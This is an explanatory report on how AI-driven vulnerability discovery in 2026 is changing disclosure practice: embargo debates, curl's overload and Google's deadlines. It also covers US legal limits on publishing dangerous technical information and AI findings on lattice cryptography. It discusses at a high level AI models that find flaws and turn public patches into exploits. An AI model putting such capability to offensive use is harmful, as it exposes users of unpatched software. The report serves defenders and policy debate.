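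Anthropic has answered part of this objection. The expansion in June added power, water and health care organisations, and the company also scans open-source software that small firms use. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is reasonable when only a few can take part. But small companies that write their own software still had to wait, although publicly available models could already find many of the flaws in it.

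### What other laboratories did

In 2025, before Anthropic's project began, OpenAI published its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that people or AI agents find in other people's software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says that OpenAI's systems had already found unknown flaws in such software. When OpenAI announced its bug-finding agent in October 2025, it said that it preferred cooperation to rigid deadlines, which can put pressure on developers. By Sonatype's tally in spring 2026, OpenAI claimed ten catalogued flaws in open-source projects and contributions to more than 3,000 fixes.

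Smaller companies have also reported flaws in bulk. AISLE, a start-up, claimed credit for finding over 180 catalogued flaws in more than 30 projects, including all twelve disclosed one day in January in OpenSSL, a widely used security library. XBOW sent 1,060 reports in about 90 days through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite people to test their software. The companies on HackerOne had asked for reports, unlike most volunteer maintainers. Neither total is directly comparable with Anthropic's, because each company counts at a different stage.

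Google has changed its rules the most. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Google's Project Zero team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. The team could no longer negotiate with software makers about each flaw, so on 13 November it adopted a fixed disclosure deadline, which runs from the date of the report whether or not a patch exists.

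| | Deadline after the report | Wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from January 2027 | 30 days if serious, otherwise 45 | 30 days |
| Google, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Google, new policy | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | None |

The two companies disagree about whether waiting after the patch still protects anyone. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the delay only creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's testers reported in April that Mythos Preview could turn a public fix into a working exploit without human help, which supports her argument. Anthropic's 30-day wait may still hinder attackers who lack such a capable model, though there are fewer and fewer of them.

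They also disagree about severity. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix serious flaws. Google treats all the flaws it reports alike, because severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic's rule seems more useful to a maintainer who has many reports and little time, and needs to know which to fix first. Google's rule is easier to automate, and Project Zero reports only flaws of some importance anyway.

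Google decided to shorten its deadline gradually after consulting the makers to which it most often reports flaws. They feared that a sudden change would expose users to unpatched flaws, and that engineers would rush to fix the flaws Google reported before worse ones that had no deadline. Some makers might also conclude that they could never meet a 30-day limit and stop trying.

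## Open-source maintainers' dispute over keeping AI-found flaws secret

Google's shorter deadline worried software makers with paid security staff. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and by spring 2026 some projects were receiving AI-assisted reports so fast that their maintainers asked whether keeping the flaws secret was still worthwhile. An embargo is an agreed period in which everyone who knows of a reported flaw keeps it secret. It protects users only if no attacker finds the flaw in the meantime, and nobody knew how likely attackers had become to do so.

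### The argument against embargoes

On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who helps coordinate security for the cloud software OpenStack, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) to oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source developers. He wrote that he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also worried that companies that run public AI services may train new models on users' questions, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw might reveal it to other users.

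Jacob Bachmeyer made the fullest case in the replies that maintainers should refuse embargoes on AI-found flaws and fix them quickly in public. Bachmeyer argued that a model will give similar answers to people who ask similar questions, and a maintainer cannot know who else has asked. Another honest user would send in a duplicate report, but an attacker would report nothing and start breaking into computers while the maintainers kept the flaw secret. Bachmeyer added that working in secret also delays the patch.

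The developer Willy Tarreau was increasingly doing this already. He thought the model's strength hardly mattered, since a determined attacker could run a small model several times and eventually find the flaws that a large one finds quickly. If he is right, withholding the best models protects users less than it appears to.

Stanley was as concerned about workload as about attackers. His projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but he wrote in a second message that they were handling so many secret reports that some leaked by accident. Developers were also using public AI services on embargoed flaws to keep up. If the reports were public from the start, many more people could help. Overload would be a reason to drop embargoes even if attackers rarely rediscovered the flaws.

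Other large projects seemed to be reaching the same view. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle cited the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system, and three programs that look up internet addresses.

### The argument for a few days' secrecy

Lucas Holt, who maintains a small operating system called MidnightBSD, objected that people aren't necessarily looking for a flaw just because they could find it. They scan large, popular projects but may never scan small ones. Publishing a flaw in a small project could therefore direct attackers to something they would have missed, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

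Holt asked readers to imagine a hobbyist who learns of a public flaw while at their day job. The hobbyist can't start on a patch until the evening, then has to test it, and the release takes hours. Holt thought a few days would be reasonable and did not expect 90. He said the file-copying program rsync had recently needed a few more days than it got. He also wanted anyone who publishes a flaw to have their AI write a possible patch.

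Stanley agreed with all of this, and said he had been asking about large projects. On that reading the two men hardly disagreed.

Stanley also passed on objections from colleagues. Some business contracts promise that an AI service will not learn from a customer's questions, and new data took about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than his embargoes last. Both points make leaks through training less worrying, but two people could still ask the same question independently. Another colleague noted that AI searches are slow and expensive. Saying that anybody could repeat one may therefore mean little more than that anybody with enough time and money could find any flaw. This objection is good in principle, but its strength depends on how many people are paying for the searches.

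An account belonging to ROI AI, an AI vendor, was the most hostile to publishing. It argued that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones rush them and help attackers. It later complained that OpenStack had made one of its reports public, and said it would not have reported the flaw if it had known that would happen. The vendor was promoting a product, and Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with a machine. But the warning deserves some attention, because a project that publishes everything may receive fewer reports from people who want their findings kept private.

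### What a public fix gives away

Anyone can read open-source code, including every change to it. Even if nobody announces a flaw, a reader can compare the code before and after the fix, see which lines the maintainers changed, and work out what was wrong with them.

Tarreau's answer is to leave unnecessary details out of the note that accompanies each change, so that a security fix looks like routine work. Few people used to read every change in a busy project, which may make ten a day, but an AI model can, so this disguise probably won't work for long.

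Most users are still unprotected at this point. They get their software from distributors such as Red Hat, which package thousands of programs together and often ship older versions. A distributor may have to adapt and test a fix for its own version before releasing it. Advance notice lets it have an update ready on the day the flaw becomes public; otherwise, it starts work at the same time as the attackers. The disclosure of a flaw nicknamed Copy Fail left distributors unprepared, a situation in which users may remain exposed even though the original project has a fix.

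Douglas Bagnall works on Samba, which lets other systems share files with Windows computers. He argued for coordinating fixes, whether or not the flaws stay secret for long. AI makes it easier to turn a patch into an attack, he reasoned, so it matters more that everyone patches at once. He also doubted that all projects need the same rule. Some of his colleagues seem to work full-time on planning OpenStack upgrades, while small programs on their own computers update automatically.

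### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 give an idea of how common rediscovery was before AI. They measured different things.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws other people had later made public. Outsiders disclosed 5.76% of the flaws that were still secret in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. Over the full 14 years, the figure was about 40%.

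Hanno Böck, a critic of the report, objected that nobody could know the true rate from such data. If a foreign intelligence agency had found one of the flaws and kept it secret, Ablon and Bogart would have counted it as undiscovered, so their figures are better read as a minimum. Ablon and Bogart also warned that several people using the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones.

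Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the records of four software projects instead. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it. Of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, 12.7% were rediscovered. The rate was 21.9% for Android and 10.8% for the Chrome browser, but only two of 57 flaws in the security library OpenSSL were rediscovered. For Android and Chrome, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

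This method also has gaps. The count mostly stops once a flaw is public, because people then have little reason to report it, and the count leaves out attackers, who don't report what they find. Herr and colleagues had to revise their first version because it included duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated. They noted that attackers are more likely to also use a search tool when it is widely available.

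Reports from 2026 suggest this is now happening with AI. Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said that kernel developers received duplicate reports within the few days it took to accept a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Bagnall estimated that more than one person had reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs. The invalid reports were all wrong in different ways, so the overlap does not come from models producing the same false report.

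ROI AI disputed this, saying that nobody had called any of its dozen OpenStack reports a duplicate. If a third of all flaws had a second finder, the chance that none of twelve reports was a duplicate would be (2/3)^12, or less than 1%. But the lack of duplicate notices is weak evidence because, as Bachmeyer pointed out, many overwhelmed maintainers no longer reply to AI-written reports.

A third is more than twice the 2017 average, but it is one developer's estimate, and none of the others gave a number. Because all of these maintainers work on famous software, their experience supports Stanley's view of large projects but provides almost no evidence about whether anyone is scanning Holt's.

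### When an embargo stops helping

An invented example shows how much depends on the rate of rediscovery. Suppose maintainers need 90 days to fix a flaw in secret but only 20 days in public, because more people can help. Attackers know about the flaw for all 20 days of the public fix, but during the secret fix they know about it only after one of them finds it, if any does. If the chance of an attacker finding the flaw within a year is p, the chance within 90 days is 1 − (1 − p)^(90/365).

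| Chance that an attacker finds it within a year | Chance within the 90 days | Average days of exposure if secret | Days of exposure that secrecy avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.5% | 0.7 | 19.3 |
| 20% | 5% | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| 50% | 16% | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| 90% | 43% | 21.3 | −1.3 |
| 99% | 68% | 36.2 | −16.2 |

If flaws are rediscovered at roughly the rate RAND measured, the embargo avoids nearly all the exposure. Its value falls as rediscovery becomes more common, and at about 90% a year it starts to do harm. If the maintainers could finish a public fix in five days, that threshold would drop to about 37% a year.

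The length of the embargo matters at least as much. Even if an attacker has a 90% chance of finding the flaw within a year, the chance within any five days is only about 3%. If the maintainers can write a patch in that time, a short embargo adds very little risk for users, so Holt's request seems reasonable for large projects too. But an overloaded team may not get to the report for weeks.

If Samba's duplicate reports all arrived within 90 days, one flaw in three would correspond to a yearly rediscovery rate of about 80%. But that rate covers only people who report flaws. Nobody on the list had figures for attackers, whose rate could be lower because there are fewer of them, or higher because some are better funded.

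Maintainers could answer some of these questions from their own records. The dates of duplicate reports would show how quickly flaws are rediscovered in large and small projects, and the time from report to patch would show how much secrecy slows patching. Attacks that begin during an embargo would be the most direct evidence, though many would go unnoticed. The example also assumes that attackers immediately exploit every public flaw, which overstates the danger of publishing minor ones.

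### From junk reports to valid ones

The best-documented case of overload is curl, a program and code library for transferring files over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described two very different floods of AI-written reports.

Through 2025 and early 2026, people sent curl large numbers of reports of flaws that did not exist, many of them hoping for a reward. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards. It also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, but returned in March, still without rewards, because the alternatives worked less well.

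From then on the junk reports almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, which matched or slightly exceeded the share in 2024, before AI reports took over. Better AI models were arriving in the same months, so their effect is hard to separate from that of ending the rewards. GitHub, which kept its own reward programme, was still complaining in May about reports that showed no real danger, and it began to require a working demonstration with each one. These continued complaints suggest that money had attracted at least some of the junk.

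The valid reports were harder to cope with. A maintainer can close a false report, but for a real one has to write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, and publish an advisory. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. At the April success rate, the team was reading six or seven long reports for each vulnerability.

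Stenberg, who is paid to work on curl full time, was spending nearly all of his days on these reports. He wrote that a growing backlog takes a mental toll, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Most volunteers have much less time. More than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

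In April he expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November the project had confirmed 81. Nearly all were of low or medium severity. The start-up AISLE alone had found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over the previous year or so. The count rose mostly because more people were searching for flaws, not because curl's maintainers had become careless.

### What curl changed

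In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and earlier posts describe maintainers who felt relief within days and returned to features they had neglected. Several other projects also paused. Curl had ignored a rule requiring a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such flaw came up.

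The pause gave people a rest but did not reduce the number of flaws. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of the pause. It also brought in no money, because no company signed up for the paid help he had promised to keep providing during July. The early September release fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl and its library, and the October release fixed 22.

Curl made the larger change on 26 October, when it began asking people to report flaws of low and medium severity in its public issue tracker, which its earlier policy had expressly forbidden. Only high and critical flaws stay private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were less severe than that, so most of the work is now public.

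In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and earlier posts, Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the volume of reports. He hopes outsiders will help judge how serious each flaw is. He also noticed that people with AI tools immediately searched each fix curl announced for mistakes, and he would like them to do so before the release. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use the minor flaws.

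Curl still handles its worst flaws in the traditional way. On 15 September it received a report of a highly serious flaw and confirmed it within hours. The project kept the details secret, arranged to warn distributors and paying customers, and released the fix on 14 October, two weeks earlier than planned. Sorting flaws by severity seems a better rule than sorting them by whether AI found them, especially since every recent report to curl has involved AI. The rule depends on someone grading each flaw correctly at the start, but Stenberg considers the risk of a mistake small because researchers almost never understate their findings.

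Curl had asked to join a scanning service that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects. On 5 November, soon after the new system began, the service emailed curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg posted them publicly over several days to spare his team. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The remaining report was backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described.

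Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. Many of the findings confirmed in Project Glasswing may likewise be real problems that don't meet the affected projects' standards for a vulnerability. When Stenberg wrote about the scan, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing, and he wondered whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

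## What US law can keep from being published

Curl's maintainers decided for themselves which flaws to keep private. In a few fields, the US government can decide whether information stays private, instead of the person who holds it. Its main powers cover patent applications, nuclear weapons and exports. Congress created most of these powers during or soon after wars.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press, limits all of these powers. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance instead of penalizing it afterwards.

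### Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office screens new applications and refers those that might affect national security to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent. The mildest orders mainly prevent unlawful exports, while the strictest forbid the inventor from telling anyone about the invention without permission. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. An order normally lasts a year, but agencies can keep renewing it.

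The patent office has little say in which inventions are kept secret. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) found that the office could do little more than point out that someone had already published the invention. Agency heads had also delegated the secrecy decision to officials far below them.

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies had requested 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in fiscal 2020. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) says that only about 50 of the 600,000 applications received each year end up under an order, which is close to the 2020 count but far below the 2024 one. Even 356 would be only about one application in 1,700. Most of the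 inventions have some connection to the government, and private inventors received only 76 of the 674 new orders from fiscal 2020 through 2024, with none in 2024.

Patent applications get this attention because a good one also gives an enemy instructions for making the invention. The committee's report gives the example of a paint the Navy had during the Second World War, which let ships stay at sea for 18 months without losing much speed. The Navy's patent lawyer testified that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application "is a book which tells the complete story".

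The review process starts only when somebody files a patent application, so the same instructions posted on a website would never reach the reviewers. The committee complained that private inventors had to choose between publishing without protection and risking a secrecy order. Defensive publishers don't want a patent, so they have no reason to take that risk. Requiring them to submit their texts first would hardly be practical. At 600,000 applications a year, the patent office would need about 950 years to review the 570 million entries that Schneider counted in All Prior Art.

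It is also unclear whether secrecy orders on private inventors are constitutional. The committee found in 1980 that no court had tested the Act against the First Amendment, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2013 that nobody seemed to have brought such a challenge. Inventors can claim compensation, but the committee counted only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders.

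### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known attempt to stop an American publication because of its technical content involved *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. In February 1979 the magazine sent the Department of Energy an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, and asked the department to check its accuracy. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

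The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines Restricted Data as "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and about certain nuclear materials, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without anyone having to classify it. The government argued in a brief, quoted in the New York Law Journal, that the definition covered a private author's original work.

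Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction against the article on 26 March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster by avoiding dead ends, though he did not think the article alone was enough, since building a bomb would also take a large industry and many scientists. Some of the material was already public, but Warren thought Morland's selection could still be harmful because recognising the relevant facts had taken skill. Bostrom later called this kind of risk an attention hazard.

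Warren then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. The usual weakness of this argument from irreversibility is that a terrible enough outcome can justify almost any restriction, however unlikely the outcome is. Warren did at least require evidence that the article would speed up a country's work.

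In June the magazine asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. Officials had declassified government reports containing it by mistake, and the reports had then been on a library's open shelves for several years. The court refused, holding that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain. Patent law can treat different things as public than secrecy law does. A patent court might well have treated the same reports as prior art if interested readers could have found them.

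Warren also distinguished Morland's detailed account from press articles "merely mentioning numerous concepts that may or may not be important". By that reasoning, an untested list of a million candidates would be harder to stop than a short article explaining which ones work. A ranked list would fall somewhere in between.

The injunction lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, worked out his own design from public sources without seeing Morland's article. A Wisconsin newspaper printed his letter about it on 16 September. The government dropped the case because it no longer had a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. During the case, scientists at a government laboratory had complained that the government had confirmed Morland was largely right by going to court.

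No appeals court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* says that Warren's opinion still provides precedent. However, other courts do not have to follow it, and the appeals court vacated the injunction. Warren also said he could have stopped the article even without the Atomic Energy Act. That would matter a great deal in biology and chemistry, which have no born-secret rule, but it is one judge's view from an unfinished case. The Federation of American Scientists had warned him that research on recombinant DNA might one day produce a similar dispute.

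### Cryptographers and the NSA

A dispute over publishing cryptography research also arose in the same years. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wrote from his home address to the engineering society that published much of the new research. He warned that publishing papers on encryption might break arms export laws. The NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own.

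Martin Hellman of Stanford and two students were due to present their work that October. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that the university's lawyer thought publication was legal. Neither the rules on classified documents nor the Atomic Energy Act applied to unclassified work on codes. The arms export law might apply, but a prosecution could fail on First Amendment grounds. The lawyer advised against letting the students speak, partly because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Hellman gave both talks while the students stood beside him, and nobody was prosecuted.

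In 1978 the government imposed patent secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and on a cheap voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle. After public protests, it lifted both orders within months, but it kept the legal power to impose them.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, first tried to get a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research, but Congress had no interest in it. He then looked for a voluntary arrangement, and a study group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer proposed one in 1981 (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

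1. An author sends a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA returns it promptly and may ask for changes, cuts or a delay, with reasons where it can give them.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director chooses two members, and the president's science adviser chooses three.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

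Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two and resolved them with the authors. Wallerstein attributes this partly to conditions that other fields lack. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency understood the subject as well as they did. The NSA still worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

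Researchers used the system for about a decade, until cryptography had so many uses that the system stopped working. Davida had feared it would become compulsory, but it never did. It also did not establish whether the government could have blocked publication of a paper if its author refused to cooperate. In 2026 the NSA again relied on requests, reportedly asking AI companies to pause their cryptography research.

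Inman later said the damage had been smaller than he expected, because few people outside governments wanted encryption at first. He also came to agree with Hellman that businesses needed it. His proposed law would have held back a technology that now protects most online payments. But Hellman was uneasy about his own reasoning. He recalled acting partly out of ego. He said he would still do most of what he did, but that the discovery could have been something as bad as nuclear weapons.

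### Bernstein and source code as speech

The arms export rules stayed in force, and in the 1990s a court had to apply the First Amendment to them. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1993 the State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and the case became *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* after the government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's rules.

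A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to proper review by a court. It stressed that it was not deciding that all software is speech.

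A few months after deciding *Bernstein*, the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, though people often cite it as having settled the matter. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after officials said they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The stronger precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

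Courts can still stop people from publishing some protected code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeal court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Because a computer can run code with hardly any human thought, the court gave the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. Someone defending a list of DNA sequences could argue that biologists read and learn from it, but the government could reply that a customer can paste a sequence into an order form without understanding it.

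### Published information in export controls

Most US export controls on technical information now exempt published material. The Commerce Department's rules, which cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, require no licence for "published" information, meaning information that anyone may obtain and pass on. Posting information on a public website counts as publishing it. The rules also exempt fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily share, as long as the researchers have not accepted limits on publishing it. The Dutch government, by contrast, required Fouchier to get a licence before he published.

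There are three main exceptions:

- Some published encryption software stays under control until its publisher makes the source code public and, for non-standard encryption, notifies the government.
- Computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun stay under control even after someone posts them online.
- The State Department's separate rules for military technology are stricter. The department has maintained that an author needs official approval before first publishing controlled technical data.

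The Commerce Department adopted the exception for guns in 2020, after a long dispute. In 2013 the State Department had told a company, Defense Distributed, to take its printable gun designs off the internet. An appeals court left that restriction in place in 2016 without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. The exception covers files that are ready for a machine to use but not ordinary descriptions of a gun. Regulators could draw a similar line between discussing a dangerous molecule or protein and publishing a file that automated equipment could use to make it, though they do not seem to have done so.

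These rules can also discourage managed access. A scientist who posts controlled technical data publicly has usually published it and needs no licence, but she may need one to send the same data to five vetted colleagues abroad who promise to keep it secret, because that is not publication.

Criminal law adds a little more protection. A 1999 statute makes it a crime to spread instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them for a violent federal crime, or to give them to a person known to have that intent. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the statute depends on intent, so it would not apply to a publisher who was merely careless.

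### What courts had said about AI output by late 2026

All of these disputes involved text written by people. As of late 2026, no American court seems to have made a final ruling on whether the First Amendment protects AI-generated text.

The nearest case was a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after talking to a chatbot from Character.AI. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage", as AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports. Some headlines announced that chatbots have no free speech rights, but she had only declined to decide the question so early in the case. The parties later settled. OpenAI faces a similar argument in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida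 State University, which was still at an early stage in July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*

Courts have gone further in disputes over false statements. The ABA Journal reports that in May 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him, finding that OpenAI had not acted negligently or with actual malice. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring that possibility. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over its AI tools. Neither ruling decided whether the government could forbid AI output in advance. In a hacking-law case in summer 2026, according to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit treated a person rather than the AI agent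 as the one who gains access to a computer. A court might treat publication the same way, but this ruling does not require it to.

Commentators are more certain than the judges. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, and that the alternative is worse because the government could then decide what AI systems may say. The law professor Peter Salib argues the opposite. In his view, when a system like ChatGPT produces text, nobody who has First Amendment rights is communicating, according to the summary in *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*

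Barthold's side can also appeal to the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so it didn't need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. On that reasoning, a text could be protected even if a machine wrote it. But in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist, even though it accepted that American professors had an interest in hearing him in person.

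A published list of candidates is probably easier to defend as speech than a chatbot's reply, because a person or company usually chose to publish it. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy sales data, the Supreme Court described creating and spreading information as speech. The publisher of a machine-made list could claim the same protection without claiming any rights for the machine. The claim would be weaker if an AI agent had generated and posted the list without anyone choosing to release it.

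Even if the First Amendment did not protect AI output, the government would still need a legal basis to stop its publication, and very little exists outside nuclear weapons and a few export categories. Courts can also restrain protected speech in extreme cases, as Warren's injunction showed. The lack of a statute is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to blocking a list of dangerous biological designs than the undecided question of whether the Constitution protects AI output.

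Laws that depend on what the publisher knew are also hard to apply to bulk publication. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of secret data does not mention an author, so an AI-generated weapon design could be born secret before anyone had read it. But the part of the Act that the government used against *The Progressive* applies only to someone with "reason to believe" that the data will harm the United States or help another country. Someone who posts a million unread entries may have no such reason, while someone who screens them and sees the warnings might. The law could therefore discourage publishers from checking what they post, unless courts treat a failure to check as reckless. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes an unusual attempt to prove a company's state of mind in Starbuck's case against Google, based on incriminating statements that Google's own chatbot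 allegedly produced.

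## The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret some weaknesses that their AI models had found in cryptography that protects the internet. Apparently no court order or statute required them to. During the same weeks, Anthropic published other AI-made discoveries about a newer kind of cryptography. The two sets of findings are unrelated, but many people confused them, and some feared that AI had already broken encryption.

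### Today's encryption and its replacement

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. This relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time with today's computers. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods most used today, rely on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Mathematicians have known this since the 1990s, but nobody has yet built a large enough machine.

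Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that should be too hard even for quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the US government's civilian standards for it. The two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A fast way to solve lattice problems could break both. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the backup for key exchange, which uses different mathematics, is still unfinished.

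The move to these standards was already under way. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan in October. The plan has federal milestones of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures, and NIST will disallow the older methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Even 2035 may be optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an older NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. Meanwhile, spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption.

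### The published lattice findings

Anthropic's most prominent lattice result is an attack that would need a large quantum computer. It applies to certain structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient, and NIST's two main standards use lattices of this kind. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the attack on those standards would take vastly more computing than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far from feasible.

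The result matters because the number of steps the attack needs grows so slowly as the problem gets larger. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that an older attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, while a new one takes n^(log₂ n). Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the older attack's step count from 2^256 to 2^512, but the new one's only from 2^64 to 2^81. The real attack has the second kind of growth, but with extra factors so large that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The attack's advantage also appears as each component gets bigger, whereas the standards reach higher security levels by adding more components of the same size.

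Anthropic's other results were reassuring. It reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and it strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer patterns to exploit. Overall, though, the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in the long-run mathematics of the two standards, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

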